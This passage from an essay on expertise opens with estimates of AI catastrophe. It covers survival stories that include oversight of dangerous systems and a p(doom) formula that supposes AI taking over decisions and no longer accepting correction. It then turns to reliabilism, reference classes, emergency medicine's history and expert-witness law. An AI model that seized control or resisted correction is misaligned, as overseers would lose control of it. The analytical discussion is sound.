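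| Oversight | If not, will people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems? | Ways of reading a model's internal workings; computer security; failure rates of equipment and operators |

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne raise problems for every story. A technical plateau may not be enough, because millions of AI systems with merely human abilities could be dangerous if they ran much of the economy and many weapons. A ban would need rival countries to cooperate when each could gain by continuing to develop AI. An accident might persuade them, but small accidents probably wouldn't, and large ones are less likely. Alignment is difficult because even systems that cared nothing about humans might compete with them for energy and materials. If some systems left people alone, companies would go back to building ones they could put to work.

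Oversight has to work for a few thousand years, because that is the period of survival the paper considers. If it had only a 0.1 percent chance of failing each year, the chance of getting through 3,000 years without a failure would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. An engineer asked only about the next decade might reasonably call the same system safe.

The paper's definition of destruction also affects the answer. It covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of the ability to make meaningful choices. It leaves out futures in which AI systems hold political power but let people run their own lives, although a permanent loss of human control is often counted as a catastrophe.

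Dividing the question doesn't always produce parts that each belong to a single field. Whether a ban would last depends on politics, but also on whether inspectors could find a hidden data centre, which is partly an engineering problem. Ballantyne finds the same difficulty with free will. Philosophers might narrow the question to whether freedom is compatible with earlier events determining later ones, but even that question draws on psychological experiments and the philosophy of science. Dividing further may eventually produce questions that one specialist can answer, but it also leaves more answers to combine.

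### How small errors add up

All four survival stories have to fail for humanity to be destroyed. If each has a 50 percent chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 percent. If each has a 75 percent chance, the result is 0.75⁴, or about 32 percent. Estimating 75 percent when the right figure is 50 is a fairly modest mistake, but repeating it for all four stories makes the final estimate about five times too high.

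Errors don't always build up in this way. If two of the estimates are too high by a factor of 1.5 and the other two are too low by the same factor, the errors cancel. But a person's errors often have a common source. An optimist may trust scientists, governments and engineers too much, and a pessimist too little. Consulting a different specialist on each component would help, unless the specialists all came from a community that selected for the same outlook.

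The failures may not be independent either. A race between companies could make governments reluctant to impose a ban, leave less time for work on alignment and encourage careless oversight. At the extreme, if the four stories each had a 50 percent chance of failing but always failed together, the chance of destruction would be 50 percent rather than 6.25 percent. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne deal with this by estimating the chance that each story succeeds given that the earlier ones have failed. People can then multiply the chances of failure without assuming independence. But a specialist in oversight then has to judge how well it would work on extremely powerful systems with dangerous goals, and may have tested it only on much weaker ones.

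Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne conclude that optimists would need unreasonable confidence in their survival stories to rule out any significant risk. That conclusion depends on how much risk counts as significant. If each of the four stories had a 68 percent chance of succeeding after the earlier ones had failed, humanity's chance of being destroyed would be about 1 percent. An optimist could reach that estimate without being nearly certain of any one story, though many people would still consider the risk significant.

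Because destruction requires all the stories to fail, knowledge of one component can sometimes justify a low estimate of the chance of destruction but never a high one. Suppose an engineer had excellent evidence that oversight would fail at most 2 percent of the time, even under the worst conditions. The chance of destruction could then be at most 2 percent, whatever happened in politics or computer science. Excellent evidence that oversight would fail would not justify a high estimate, because a ban might still save everyone. So a single field could in principle settle the question in the optimists' favour, as in Ballantyne's defence from conclusive evidence, but no field has yet produced a result that strong.

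### Different ways to divide the same question

The total also depends on how someone divides the question. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use four different components:

- *p₁* is the probability that transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people.
- *p₂* is the probability that it then takes over the most important decisions.
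- *p₃* is the probability that its goals are misaligned, or incompatible with human flourishing.
- *p₄* is the probability that, if its goals are good at first, nobody can correct them when circumstances change.

There are two paths to disaster. The system's goals could be wrong from the start, or they could be right at first but become harmful later, when it no longer accepts correction. Growiec and Prettner add the two together:

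p(doom) = *p₁p₂p₃* + *p₁p₂*(1 − *p₃*)*p₄*

If all four components are 50 percent, the first path contributes 12.5 percent and the second 6.25 percent, for a total of about 19 percent. This is three times the total from four survival stories that each have a 50 percent chance of failing. The two papers define disaster somewhat differently, but most of the gap comes from how they divide the question. Answering 50 percent to everything because you have no idea is therefore not a neutral position, since a different list of questions would change your total.

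People who agree on the total may also disagree about nearly everything else. In another of Growiec and Prettner's examples, transformative AI is certain to arrive, but it has only a 30 percent chance of taking over and, if it does, a 30 percent chance of having misaligned goals. With *p₄* at 50 percent, the total is about 20 percent, almost the same as before. Someone with these views expects people to stay in control, while someone who answers 50 percent throughout thinks a takeover is as likely as not.

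Asking experts about each component would reveal such differences, and would show whether machine-learning researchers and political scientists disagree most about their own subjects or each other's. Growiec and Prettner say they know of no one who has asked experts to estimate their four components. They illustrate the formula with numbers that match the public estimates of well-known people, but warn readers not to attribute the numbers to those people. Forecasters have, however, estimated the six premises of a different argument, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published in 2021.

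### What an expert on the whole would need

The strictest standard for expertise on the whole question is competence on every component. It follows most directly from Ballantyne's account, since he thinks answering a hybridized question reliably normally requires enough evidence and skill from each field involved. Mele met this standard for free will by adding some science to his philosophy. For AI catastrophe, the components in the table require knowledge of machine learning, hardware, international politics, economics, computer security and more, and probably no one is an expert in all of them.

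This standard may be too strict, because it would probably mean that no individual is an expert on what killed the dinosaurs. Scientists can have good reason to accept the asteroid theory, because a group can have all the necessary expertise even if no single member does. But a group with one specialist for each component still has to produce a joint answer. Someone must notice, for example, if the political scientist has assumed that AI will improve slowly and the security specialist that it will improve fast.

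A more lenient standard requires competence only on the components that most affect the total. Suppose well-informed people agree that the chance of no lasting ban is between 85 and 95 percent, but their estimates of the chance that alignment fails range from 10 to 80 percent. Choosing the wrong end of the range changes the total by only about 12 percent of its value for the ban, but eightfold for alignment. Someone who understood alignment very well but knew little about treaties could then give a much better estimate than someone with the opposite strengths.

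People need a rough grasp of every component to know which ones matter most. Specialists may also overrate the importance of whatever they study. A machine-learning researcher who thinks a ban is obviously impossible will consider alignment the most important component, but a historian of arms control might reply that the researcher dismissed a ban without looking at the evidence. The components' relative importance could also change if a technical discovery settled one and left another as the main source of disagreement.

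The remaining option is to require skill in judging and combining what specialists say. People who write clinical guidelines do something like this. They may not have run any of the trials, but they know which to trust and how the results fit together. An equivalent expert on AI catastrophe would know whom to ask about each component, check that the specialists had made compatible assumptions, and notice when one cause could make several safeguards fail together.

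Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, give some support to this standard. They think trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but that this isn't enough to justify trespassing. Trespassers must also know how and to whom to defer, which means taking others' opinions and the shape of existing debates very seriously.

Levy gives a reason to doubt that an outsider can do this when specialists disagree. Someone might trust one expert over another because the second has a financial interest in the answer. But judging how much that interest has distorted the expert's views also takes expertise, so Levy regards the attempt as very similar to trespassing. Ballantyne acknowledges a similar problem with his advice to collaborate, since an outsider may not be able to tell whether a colleague's views are typical of the field.

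People who combine specialists' estimates don't always have to choose between them. If two equally credible specialists put the chance that oversight fails at 25 and 75 percent, someone could use 50 percent and report how the total would change with either specialist's figure. Deciding that the specialists are equally credible still takes judgment, but it takes less knowledge of oversight than deciding which of them is right.

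Judging and combining is the only one of these standards that one person could realistically meet. Researchers could also test the skill on other hybridized questions, such as whether a new aircraft will enter service on time, which depends on engineers, suppliers and regulators. A good record on such questions would be evidence of skill at combining specialists' answers, but those specialists have dealt with many earlier aircraft, while specialists on AI catastrophe have no earlier cases to learn from. Even combining their answers perfectly would not correct an error they all shared.

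## Which groupings of questions can have reliable experts

If any set of questions can be a domain, as Ballantyne's definition allows, then everyone is an expert in something. All the questions that a particular person can answer correctly would form a domain. That person would score 100 percent on it, and nobody else would come close, because it includes questions about personal details such as the names of the person's cousins.

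Raising the standard for expertise doesn't solve this triviality problem. A higher standard would exclude people who merely know more than most, such as the former chemistry students that *What Do Experts Know* mentions, but someone whose domain consists of the questions they get right would meet any standard.

Nearly everyone can find a domain in which their record looks good if they choose it after seeing their results. A commentator who has been wrong about most elections but right about three resignations may start calling himself an expert on resignations. Nobody would accept "questions I can answer" as a domain, but people do accept milder versions like this one.

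### Reliability as a weighted average

A simple formula shows how much depends on the grouping. Suppose a domain contains *n* questions. Let *a*₁ be a person's accuracy on the first question, meaning the chance of answering it correctly, and let *w*₁ be the weight of that question, with all the weights adding up to 1. The person's reliability on the domain is then:

R = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ

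If every question has the same weight, this is just the share of the questions that the person can expect to get right.

Suppose a domain contains both machine-learning questions and political questions, and two people, A and B, answer them. A gets 90 percent of the machine-learning questions right and 55 percent of the political ones. B gets 60 percent and 80 percent. If machine learning has 80 percent of the weight, A's reliability is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 55, or 83 percent, and B's is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 80, or 64 percent. The table shows how their reliabilities change with the weights.

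| Weight on machine learning | Weight on politics | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 83% | 64% |
| 45% | 55% | 71% | 71% |
| 20% | 80% | 62% | 76% |

Neither A's nor B's knowledge changes from row to row. If the pass mark for expertise were 70 percent, only A would be an expert in the top row, and only B in the bottom row.

Questions in a grouping are hard to weight neutrally. If every question counts equally, whoever writes the list decides how much each subject counts, perhaps without noticing. A machine-learning researcher might write eight questions about her own subject and two about politics, because she sees more distinctions in the subject she knows. Weighting questions by importance is no more neutral, because different questions matter to a minister negotiating a treaty and an engineer testing a model.

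Sometimes the weights make no difference. Someone who scored 95 percent on machine learning and 85 percent on politics would have a higher average than both A and B under any weighting of the two subjects. A listener with a purely political question can also ignore the averages and ask B.

The average can mislead a listener whose question needs correct answers in both subjects. If errors in the two subjects are independent, A gets both parts right 0.9 × 0.55 of the time, or about 50 percent, and B gets both right 0.6 × 0.8 of the time, or 48 percent. So A and B are almost equally good at such questions, and neither is very good. Asking A about the machine learning and B about the politics would give two correct answers 0.9 × 0.8 of the time, or 72 percent.

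### The generality problem

The same difficulty arises for reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if and only if the process that produced it reliably leads to true beliefs. Alvin Goldman, whose definitions of expertise prompted much of the recent debate, proposed the theory in 1979. It explains why people should trust careful observation more than wishful thinking. But any process belongs to many types at once, and the theory has to specify which type must be reliable.

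Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, describe Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and believes that there is a maple nearby. Her belief seems justified. The exact sequence of events in her eyes and brain happens only once, so only a type of process can have a success rate. But this process belongs to several types, including seeing, identifying a tree by its leaves and, because the window is solid, identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction. People are generally good at recognising trees by their leaves and bad at recognising trees behind solid obstructions.

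Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. It must select types by a principle, rather than picking whichever type gives the right result in each case. It must fit plausible judgments about which beliefs are justified. And it must describe the types without assuming which beliefs are justified, which rules out a type like "belief based on adequate evidence". The domain "questions I can answer" fails a similar condition, because nobody can tell whether a new question belongs to it without finding out whether I get it right.

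Everyday categories don't meet these conditions. A quick glance justifies believing that there is a tree in the garden, but not that it has exactly 4,000 leaves. Scientific categories don't meet them either, according to Conee and Feldman, because the same act of seeing is an electrochemical, a perceptual and a visual process, and scientists use all three descriptions.

Making the type as narrow as possible causes a different problem. Conee and Feldman imagine Jones, who has decided that nine is the magic number for elms. He counts the notches on a leaf, divides by six, gets nine and concludes that the tree is an elm. If only elms have leaves that look like this, everyone who follows exactly this process will always be right. By this standard Jones is as reliable as a botanist, although his reasoning is nonsense.

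Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, examine a more precise proposal by the philosopher James Beebe. His rule starts with all the processes that solve the same kind of problem in the same way, then keeps dividing them as long as the division changes the success rate. Dividing sightings of trees into near and distant ones would change it, while dividing them by day of the week probably wouldn't. The relevant type is the broadest one whose success rate no further division would change. Dutant and Olsson prove that this rule either gives no definite answer or makes every true belief reliable and every false one unreliable. The equivalent mistake with experts would be to divide their answers into right and wrong ones, which changes the success rate more than any other division could.

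Conee and Feldman think the generality problem may well be fatal to reliabilism. The problem is less serious for someone choosing an adviser. Dutant and Olsson point out that we don't strictly need to find a single correct type if all the candidates are reliable, or if none is. Likewise, if a cardiologist does well on both irregular heartbeats and heart disease in general, a patient doesn't have to decide which of the two is the cardiologist's domain. The choice matters only when reasonable groupings lead to different verdicts, as they do for A and B.

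### The reference class problem

Probabilities also depend on how people group things. Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, will live to 61. Most fifty-year-old Englishmen live that long, but fewer people with tuberculosis do. Smith belongs to both groups, and to many others, each with its own survival rate. A more specific group seems better, but a group so specific that it contains only Smith has no rate to look up. The group used to calculate the rate is called the reference class, and writers have discussed the difficulty of choosing one since at least John Venn's *The Logic of Chance* in 1866.

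Philosophers have usually seen the reference class problem as a difficulty for people who think probabilities are frequencies. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it also affects the other main theories of probability, or at least the versions informative enough to guide decisions. His partial solution is to treat all probabilities as conditional. Smith then has one chance of reaching 61 given that he is an Englishman of fifty, another given that he has tuberculosis, and so on, but no unconditional chance. Hájek concedes that the insurer still has to decide which of these to use.

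A forecaster's reliability can only be judged within a particular domain, which is one reason people say "an expert in" something. But someone with a single question about a coming election in Slovenia still has to decide whether to look at the forecaster's record on politics, on elections, or on elections in small countries. The broadest record includes many questions unlike this one, while the narrowest may contain only two forecasts.

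The same problem arises in estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe. Few past inventions have killed millions of people, but many arrivals of a more powerful group in other people's territory have ended badly for the people already there. AI resembles both in some ways, so a person could know both histories perfectly and still not know which to base an estimate on.

Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* that making predictions about many individuals at once helps to mitigate the problem of choosing a reference class. Suppose one hospital predicts survival from patients' ages and another from their diagnoses, and the predictions disagree about 2,000 people. Counting how many of them survive will show which hospital's predictions were further off for that group, but nobody can do this for an event that happens only once.

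### Grue and projectible groupings

Nelson Goodman's "grue" example shows that a good record in a group doesn't always justify predictions about the rest of it. Goodman invented the word in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). In one version, an object is grue if it is green and examined before 2030, or blue and not examined before 2030. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. If a perfect record were enough to justify a prediction, people could conclude that all emeralds are grue, so emeralds first examined in 2031 will be blue.

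Goodman called terms like "green" projectible because observed cases support predictions about unobserved ones. "Grue" is not projectible. He thought this was because people had made many successful predictions with "green" and none with "grue", which made "green" what he called better entrenched. He allowed that a new word could get some entrenchment from related older words, since otherwise scientists could never introduce a useful new term.

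We could invent a domain called "heartvote" that contains questions about heart disease until the end of 2029 and questions about elections from then on. By the end of 2029 a good cardiologist will have an excellent record in heartvote, but that record will be no reason to ask her who will win an election in 2030. A more realistic case is a fund manager who has only worked while share prices were rising. His record is in investing, but it may be little help in predicting what he would do in a crash.

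This suggests that a real domain must be a projectible grouping, one in which a person's success on some questions is evidence of success on the rest. Chess and Portuguese meet this condition, but heartvote doesn't, nor does a list combining the weather in Lisbon with the number of goats in Norway. "Questions I can answer" is a problem for this proposal because I succeed on all of them by definition, so the proposal also needs a rule that people must be able to tell what belongs to a domain without knowing who gets it right.

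A calculation shows how projectibility works. Suppose half the people in a room have trained in cardiology and answer 90 percent of cardiology questions correctly, while the other half answer 30 percent correctly. A randomly chosen person has a 60 percent chance of getting a question right. If that person gets the first question right, the chance of getting the next one right rises to 75 percent, because the person has probably had the training. After five right answers, it is almost 90 percent. If the questions had nothing in common, so that success on one was no sign of success on another, the chance would still be 60 percent after five right answers.

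How much a right answer to one question raises the chance of a right answer to another varies from not at all to a great deal. Pupils who are good at mathematics also tend to be good at languages, so a right answer about almost anything slightly raises the chance of a right answer about everything else. If any rise were enough to put two questions in the same domain, all questions would belong to one domain, but if the rise had to be large, medicine might split into hundreds. No threshold in between seems more natural than the others.

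The rise also depends on who is answering. A doctor who can read an ECG can probably interpret a blood test too, because medical schools teach both. An engineer who learned to read ECGs while designing the machines may know nothing about blood. Denny, the ski instructor who memorized thousands of physiology answers, would probably do well on another question from the same exam but badly with a patient. People also can't judge projectibility by how similar the questions look. Kilov finds that experts often can't transfer their proficiency even to domains that seem similar.

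How projectible a grouping is depends on people's background, and it can become less projectible if schools change what they teach. So projectibility can't be a fixed property that separates real domains from false ones. It also isn't necessary for reliability. A Lisbon meteorologist who moved to Norway and took charge of the livestock census could be reliable about both the weather and the goats. But anyone checking her reliability would have to test her on both, because doing well on one would be no evidence about the other.

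Projectibility still matters to anyone who has to judge a person from a sample of their answers. Laypeople nearly always have to, because they usually can't check the questions they most need an expert for. They need some reason to think that someone who does well on the questions they can check will also do well on the rest.

### What holds a field together

Success on some questions might carry over to others because they have the same causes, require the same skill, or are covered by the same training. *Interfield Theories* (Darden and Maull, 1977) combines several of these ideas in its account of a scientific field. A field has a central problem, facts related to that problem, general expectations about what sort of explanation would solve it, and techniques for working on it. It often has its own vocabulary, and it may have theories, though it can begin without any. The table uses the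 paper's example of genetics and matches each element to the closest account of domains.

| Element | In genetics | Closest account |
|---|---|---|
| Central problem | Why offspring inherit characteristics in certain patterns | Set of questions |
| Related facts | Which fruit flies have which eye colour | Subject matter |
| Explanatory aim | To explain the patterns by material units, the genes | Subject matter |
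| Techniques | Breeding experiments | Trained skill or method |

Darden and Maull deliberately leave out communities because they want to explain how ideas change rather than how institutions do. But they also say that a field begins when someone sees a promising way to solve an important problem and starts a line of research. Someone who uses the right technique on the right problem doesn't found a field if nobody follows. Gregor Mendel is an example, since other scientists largely ignored his pea experiments for more than 30 years. A field therefore needs people who carry on the work, so a community of specialists is easy to add to the account.

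Joining the accounts makes it much harder for an arbitrary grouping to qualify as a domain, because neither "questions I can answer" nor heartvote has a central problem or techniques. The account is less helpful about how broad a field is. Darden and Maull offer no rule for deciding whether biology is one field or many, and suspect that the answer depends on the period and on what a historian wants to know. They also don't expect fields to divide science without overlaps.

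A question that crosses two fields doesn't always create a third field. Geneticists in the early twentieth century wanted to know where genes were, which breeding experiments couldn't show. Cytologists, who studied cells under the microscope, could see the chromosomes. The theory that genes are on the chromosomes connected the two fields, but each kept its own problem and techniques. Darden and Maull call this kind of theory an interfield theory. They suspect that Shapere would have said the two sets of facts had become one domain.

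The study of AI catastrophe might become a field with its own techniques, or it might remain a set of connections between machine learning, security and politics. In the second case, its experts would be people who know how a finding in one of these fields changes the conclusions of another.

Darden and Maull say their account isn't meant to separate science from everything else. Astrology has every element in the table, so a grouping of questions can fit the account even if no one answers them reliably.

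### How emergency medicine became a specialty

Some groupings cut across established subjects and still have good experts. Emergency physicians see heart attacks, broken wrists, overdoses and feverish babies, all of which other specialists treated before emergency medicine became a specialty. These cases are grouped together because the patients arrive without an appointment and may need help immediately, not because they share an organ, a disease or a technique.

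American hospitals began to set up full-time emergency services in the 1960s because the public was demanding better care, according to the American Board of Emergency Medicine (ABEM, 2025). In November 1968, 32 doctors who considered themselves emergency physicians met in Virginia to discuss forming an organisation. The medical historian Brian Zink writes in *From the Man in the Red Socks* that R. R. Hannas told them to aim for a new specialty instead. Hannas had brought a list of what they would need: a defined content, training programmes, university departments, a board with an examination, continuing education, and research.

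They had very little of this at the time. The first training programme opened in 1970. *Emergency Medicine History and Expansion into the Future* places it in Cincinnati, while *Emergency Medicine as an Academic Discipline* (1977) places it at the Medical College of Pennsylvania. By 1977 there were 32 programmes. In 1976 the new board had applied for recognition to the American Board of Medical Specialties (ABMS), to which the existing specialty boards belonged.

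The other specialties had practical reasons to object. ACEP Now's *The Long Road to the Recognition of Emergency Medicine* (2018), based on an interview with the emergency board's first director, explains that other departments controlled the emergency rooms of most big teaching hospitals, trained their own junior doctors there, and felt the rooms belonged to them. When emergency physicians visited the 22 existing boards to make their case, one question they faced was how they would guarantee that this training could continue. In September 1977 the ABMS rejected the application by 100 votes to 5.

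Other doctors also doubted that the new specialists had anything to be experts in. Synapse's *This Date in UCSF History* (2022) reprints an April 1980 article about San Francisco General Hospital, whose senior doctors had just decided to close its emergency training programme. Staff resignations prompted the decision, but these doctors also had doubts about the field. The chief of surgery called emergency physicians "glorified paramedics" and said surgeons were better at treating injuries. He thought 80 percent of the patients didn't have real emergencies, and was happy to leave those to emergency physicians. The acting chief of medicine replied that most internists thought themselves better qualified to treat those patients. The chief of staff, a family doctor, said such patients shouldn't be in an emergency room.

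Socrates's argument against Ion would leave emergency physicians with no expertise of their own, because surgeons know about injuries, internists know about illnesses, and family doctors know about the rest. In a 1979 essay, the emergency physician Peter Rosen described their expertise. As ALiEM, a medical education site, summarises it, emergency physicians have to tell who is seriously ill, look after many patients at once, and keep people alive before anyone knows what is wrong with them. They must also assume the worst even when it is unlikely. For example, a surgeon knows how to treat a ruptured spleen, but an emergency physician has to work out whether an unconscious patient needs a surgeon.

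After the 1977 vote, the emergency physicians met representatives of about 13 other boards. The meeting was going badly until John Wiegenstein, a founder of the emergency physicians' organisation, asked each representative how much time an emergency doctor should spend training in their specialty. ACEP Now reports that the answers added up to 15 years. Nobody could train for that long, so the discussion turned to what an emergency physician needed from each specialty.

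EP Monthly's *1978* describes fifteen months of bargaining that ended in a compromise, under which the other boards would have seats on the emergency board and help develop it. The ABMS approved emergency medicine as the 23rd American specialty on 21 September 1979 (ABEM 2019). The emergency board held its first examinations in 1980, and the ABMS voted unanimously to make it a full primary board in 1989. By 2018 there were more than 220 training programmes and more than 40,000 qualified emergency physicians, according to EMRA's *Controversies in Board Certification*.

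The votes decided who could certify emergency physicians but couldn't make anyone better at treating patients. The main change between the defeat and the approval was that rival boards had gained a say. The exact limits of the specialty also remained unclear. Anwar, in *Skills and procedures in emergency medicine*, asked the directors of 93 training programmes in emergency medicine, surgery and internal medicine about 30 skills, and found wide disagreement over whether and when emergency physicians should use them.

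Brazil and Sweden drew the boundary differently, although patients with heart attacks presumably needed much the same care there. According to *Emergency medicine in Brazil*, the field was a branch of internal medicine called "Urgency Medicine" when the country's first training programme opened in 1996. *Hoping for a domino effect* reports that emergency medicine became a specialty in Sweden after more than 12 years of work, and that public anger about waiting times helped.

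Today's rules would permit a similar application. The ABMS (2023) policy on new boards allows an interdisciplinary field if it is sufficiently distinct from existing ones. Applicants must also define the field's core content, show that its training differs from what other boards require, and explain how the field serves patients. They don't have to show that patients do better with the new specialists than with existing ones.

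The better reasons to expect emergency physicians to be reliable come from their work. They see a huge number of cases. Synapse quotes an estimate of 11 million emergency visits a year in California alone, around 1980. They have a task of their own, which they can practise and teach. For part of that task, they get the quick feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skilled intuition. For example, a patient who is unconscious from low blood sugar usually wakes within minutes of a doctor giving them sugar.

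Doctors get much worse feedback on decisions to send patients home. A patient whose chest pain turns out to be a heart attack may go to a different hospital or die at home, and the doctor may never hear about it. Rosen thought the hardest part of the job was discharging patients with vague symptoms who might have something deadly. Emergency physicians may therefore be less reliable about whom to send home than about how to keep someone breathing, even though both tasks belong to one specialty.

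### Conditions for reliable experts

Emergency medicine shows that a grouping can have reliable experts without having a single subject or technique. A grouping can meet each condition in the table to a greater or lesser degree, and the consequences of failing depend on which condition it fails. A grouping with no distinct task may still have excellent experts in its parts. If it has few cases or poor feedback, people have little chance to become reliable through experience, though they may still be able to reason from related things they have practised. If success on some questions is no evidence of success on others, a person could be reliable on all of them and nobody else would have a good way to find out.

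| Condition | What to check | In emergency medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Clear membership | Can people tell which questions belong, and how much each counts, without knowing who gets them right? | Mostly: urgent, unscheduled cases belong, though doctors dispute some skills |
| Distinct task | Is there something to do that specialists in the parts don't already do? | Yes: sorting and stabilising patients before anyone has a diagnosis |
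| Repeated cases | Have people faced many cases similar enough to learn from? | Yes: millions of visits a year |
| Quick, accurate feedback | Do people soon find out whether they were right? | Often when stabilising patients, less often after sending them home |
| Projectibility | Is success on the questions people can check evidence of success on those they can't? | Partly: doctors share the same training, but feedback differs between tasks |

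## How courts decide the field of an expert witness

Judges often have to decide the boundaries of a domain, which people can usually leave vague. In American federal courts, ordinary witnesses mostly have to stick to what they saw or heard, such as a man running out of a shop. Expert witnesses can also give opinions on things nobody in the courtroom saw, such as what made a patient ill, but only within their expertise. The judge therefore has to decide what a witness is an expert in before the jury hears the opinion.

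### General acceptance in a field

In the early 1920s James Frye stood trial for murder in Washington. His lawyers wanted the jury to hear from a scientist who had measured Frye's blood pressure while questioning him. The theory was that lying, unlike telling the truth, takes a conscious effort that raises blood pressure. The lawyers pointed out that courts already heard from people skilled in a science, art or trade when a question needed special knowledge.

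In *Frye v. United States*, the appeals court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the blood pressure test (Van Orsdel, 1923). The court required not only a skilled witness but also a technique that had "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". Physiologists and psychologists did not yet generally accept the test.

Nearly all American courts that considered the matter came to use this test, which relies on a community of specialists to judge what is reliable. The appeals court in Washington defended it in *United States v. Addison* (1974), arguing that it gives the final say to the people best qualified to judge a method. Eldridge, writing for Maryland's highest court in *Reed v. State* (1978), added that judges and juries can't run experiments. If each jury decided for itself whether a technique worked, one might convict a defendant because of it while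 another in the same courthouse ignored it.

These arguments assume that the judge has picked the right community. Van Orsdel's choice makes sense, since the test relied on claims about how emotions affect the body. But he gave no rule for choosing a field. If he had asked only people who gave lie-detector tests for a living, he would probably have found much more acceptance.

### Acceptance by whom?

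The voiceprint cases of the 1960s and 1970s depended partly on this choice. A sound spectrograph is a machine that charts how the frequencies in a recorded voice, and their intensity, change over time. An examiner compares the charts of two recordings of the same words, listens to the recordings, and judges whether the same person is speaking in both.

California's first case began with a television documentary about the 1965 Watts riots in Los Angeles. In it, a young man whose face was hidden talked about setting fires. Lawrence Kersta, an engineer who had worked for Bell Telephone's research laboratory for 39 years, compared the man's voice with a secret recording of Edward King, who was in jail on another charge. Kersta testified that the voices matched, and the jury convicted King of arson. Kersta claimed to have identified speakers correctly 99.65 percent of the time in tests on 123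 Bell employees.

When a lawyer asked Kersta whether anyone else could identify people by their voiceprints, he said he thought he was the only one, though he was teaching others. If the field was voiceprint identification, everyone in it accepted the method. But seven defence witnesses, most of them from sciences that study speech and sound, testified that it wasn't reliable enough to identify anyone in court.

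The appeals court reversed the conviction in *People v. King* (1968). Nutter wrote that a witness's field "must be carefully distinguished and limited". He noted that understanding speech takes anatomy, physiology, physics, psychology and linguistics, so Ballantyne would call identifying a speaker from a chart a hybridized question. Kersta knew physics and engineering, but his claim that every voice is unique relied on facts about throats, tongues and muscles that he had no training in. Nutter compared him to an X-ray technician, who can work the machine but isn't qualified to interpret the pictures.

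By the time of the next important Californian case, there was a community of voiceprint examiners whose views a court could consider. The police had recorded two threatening phone calls, and Lieutenant Ernest Nash of the Michigan State Police used voiceprints to match the caller's voice to that of a suspect, Robert Kelly. Nash was also the only witness on whether scientists accepted the technique. He said the people involved in voiceprint analysis considered it extremely reliable, but conceded that most of those doing the work were, like him, examiners connected with government agencies.

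Writing for a unanimous California Supreme Court in *People v. Kelly*, Richardson (1976) found this insufficient and reversed Kelly's conviction. He doubted that a single witness could speak for a whole scientific community. He also thought Nash might be unable to judge opposition to voiceprints fairly, because he had "virtually built his career" on them and had founded or joined several organisations that promoted them. Nash had prepared or reviewed 180,000 spectrograms, but Richardson regarded this as a technician's experience, which didn't qualify Nash to report what scientists thought.

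Other courts heard from Nash or his colleagues and allowed the evidence. The table, based on the accounts in Richardson and Eldridge, shows whose acceptance the judges looked for.

| Court | Whose acceptance counted | Voiceprint evidence |
|---|---|---|
| California Court of Appeal, 1968 | Scientists in the fields that study speech | Rejected |
| California Court of Appeal, 1973 | Recognised experts who would be expected to know the technique | Allowed at a preliminary hearing |
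| Massachusetts Supreme Court, 1975 | Scientists most familiar with the technique | Allowed |
| California Supreme Court, 1976 | A cross-section of scientists, including any opponents | Rejected |
| Maryland Court of Appeals, 1978 | People with enough scientific training to understand and judge the process | Rejected |

The courts chose different fields, but they also heard different evidence. In the 1973 case, for example, the trial judge later excluded the voiceprints after the phonetician Peter Ladefoged testified that scientists did not generally accept them.

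Drawing the field widely can also keep useful evidence out of court for years, because an acoustic scientist who has never examined a voiceprint may reject the technique out of unfamiliarity. Richardson accepted this delay to give scientists time to study new methods. In 1979 a committee of the US National Research Council advised great caution in using voiceprints as evidence, which supports the courts that had waited.

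Judges can sometimes divide the evidence between fields instead of choosing one field for all of it. A DNA match involves laboratory work and a calculation of how rare the matching profile is. If three genetic markers occur in 1 in 10, 1 in 20 and 1 in 50 people, multiplying the figures gives 1 in 10,000 for all three. This is right only if the markers are independent, which depends on how genes are distributed in a population. In *People v. Soto* (1999), the California Supreme Court therefore looked to population geneticists and found that they generally accepted the multiplication.

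A judge applying the Frye test to a probability of AI catastrophe would have to choose between communities that disagree, such as the safety researchers and the academics in Severin Field's survey. But the test is about techniques, and neither group has a generally accepted method for calculating the probability, even if its members agree that the risk is serious. A figure such as 10 percent would therefore probably fail whichever group the judge chose.

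### From acceptance to method

All federal courts and most state courts have since stopped using acceptance as an indirect test of reliability and now examine reliability directly, according to Maryland Appellate Blog's *The End of Frye-Reed* (2017). The main case is *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which two families claimed that a morning sickness drug had caused their children's birth defects. Lower courts had excluded the families' experts because scientists didn't generally accept their methods. The Supreme Court held that Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence had replaced the Frye test.

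Under Rule 702, a person can qualify as an expert through "knowledge, skill, experience, training, or education". As Satta summarises the rule, the testimony must also help the jury, be based on enough facts or data, and come from reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably to the case. Under *Daubert*, judges consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, and how often it gives wrong answers. They can still consider whether the method is generally accepted, but only as one factor.

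Judges who ask about the method have to decide which tests are relevant, rather than whose acceptance matters most. Kersta could have offered an error rate of 0.35 percent, based on his tests at Bell. Ladefoged had already objected that picking one voice out of 123 known employees is different from picking one out of an unknown number of people in Watts. The Bell employees also came from similar middle-class backgrounds. A method can therefore be reliable on the people its inventor tested and much less reliable on a defendant, which is a form of the reference class problem.

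In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court held that judges must also check the reliability of testimony from engineers and other experts who aren't scientists. It added that a method's general acceptance in its field doesn't help to show reliability when the field itself is unreliable, and gave astrology and necromancy as examples. Without this qualification, a community that certifies its own members could get its methods into court by agreeing on them.

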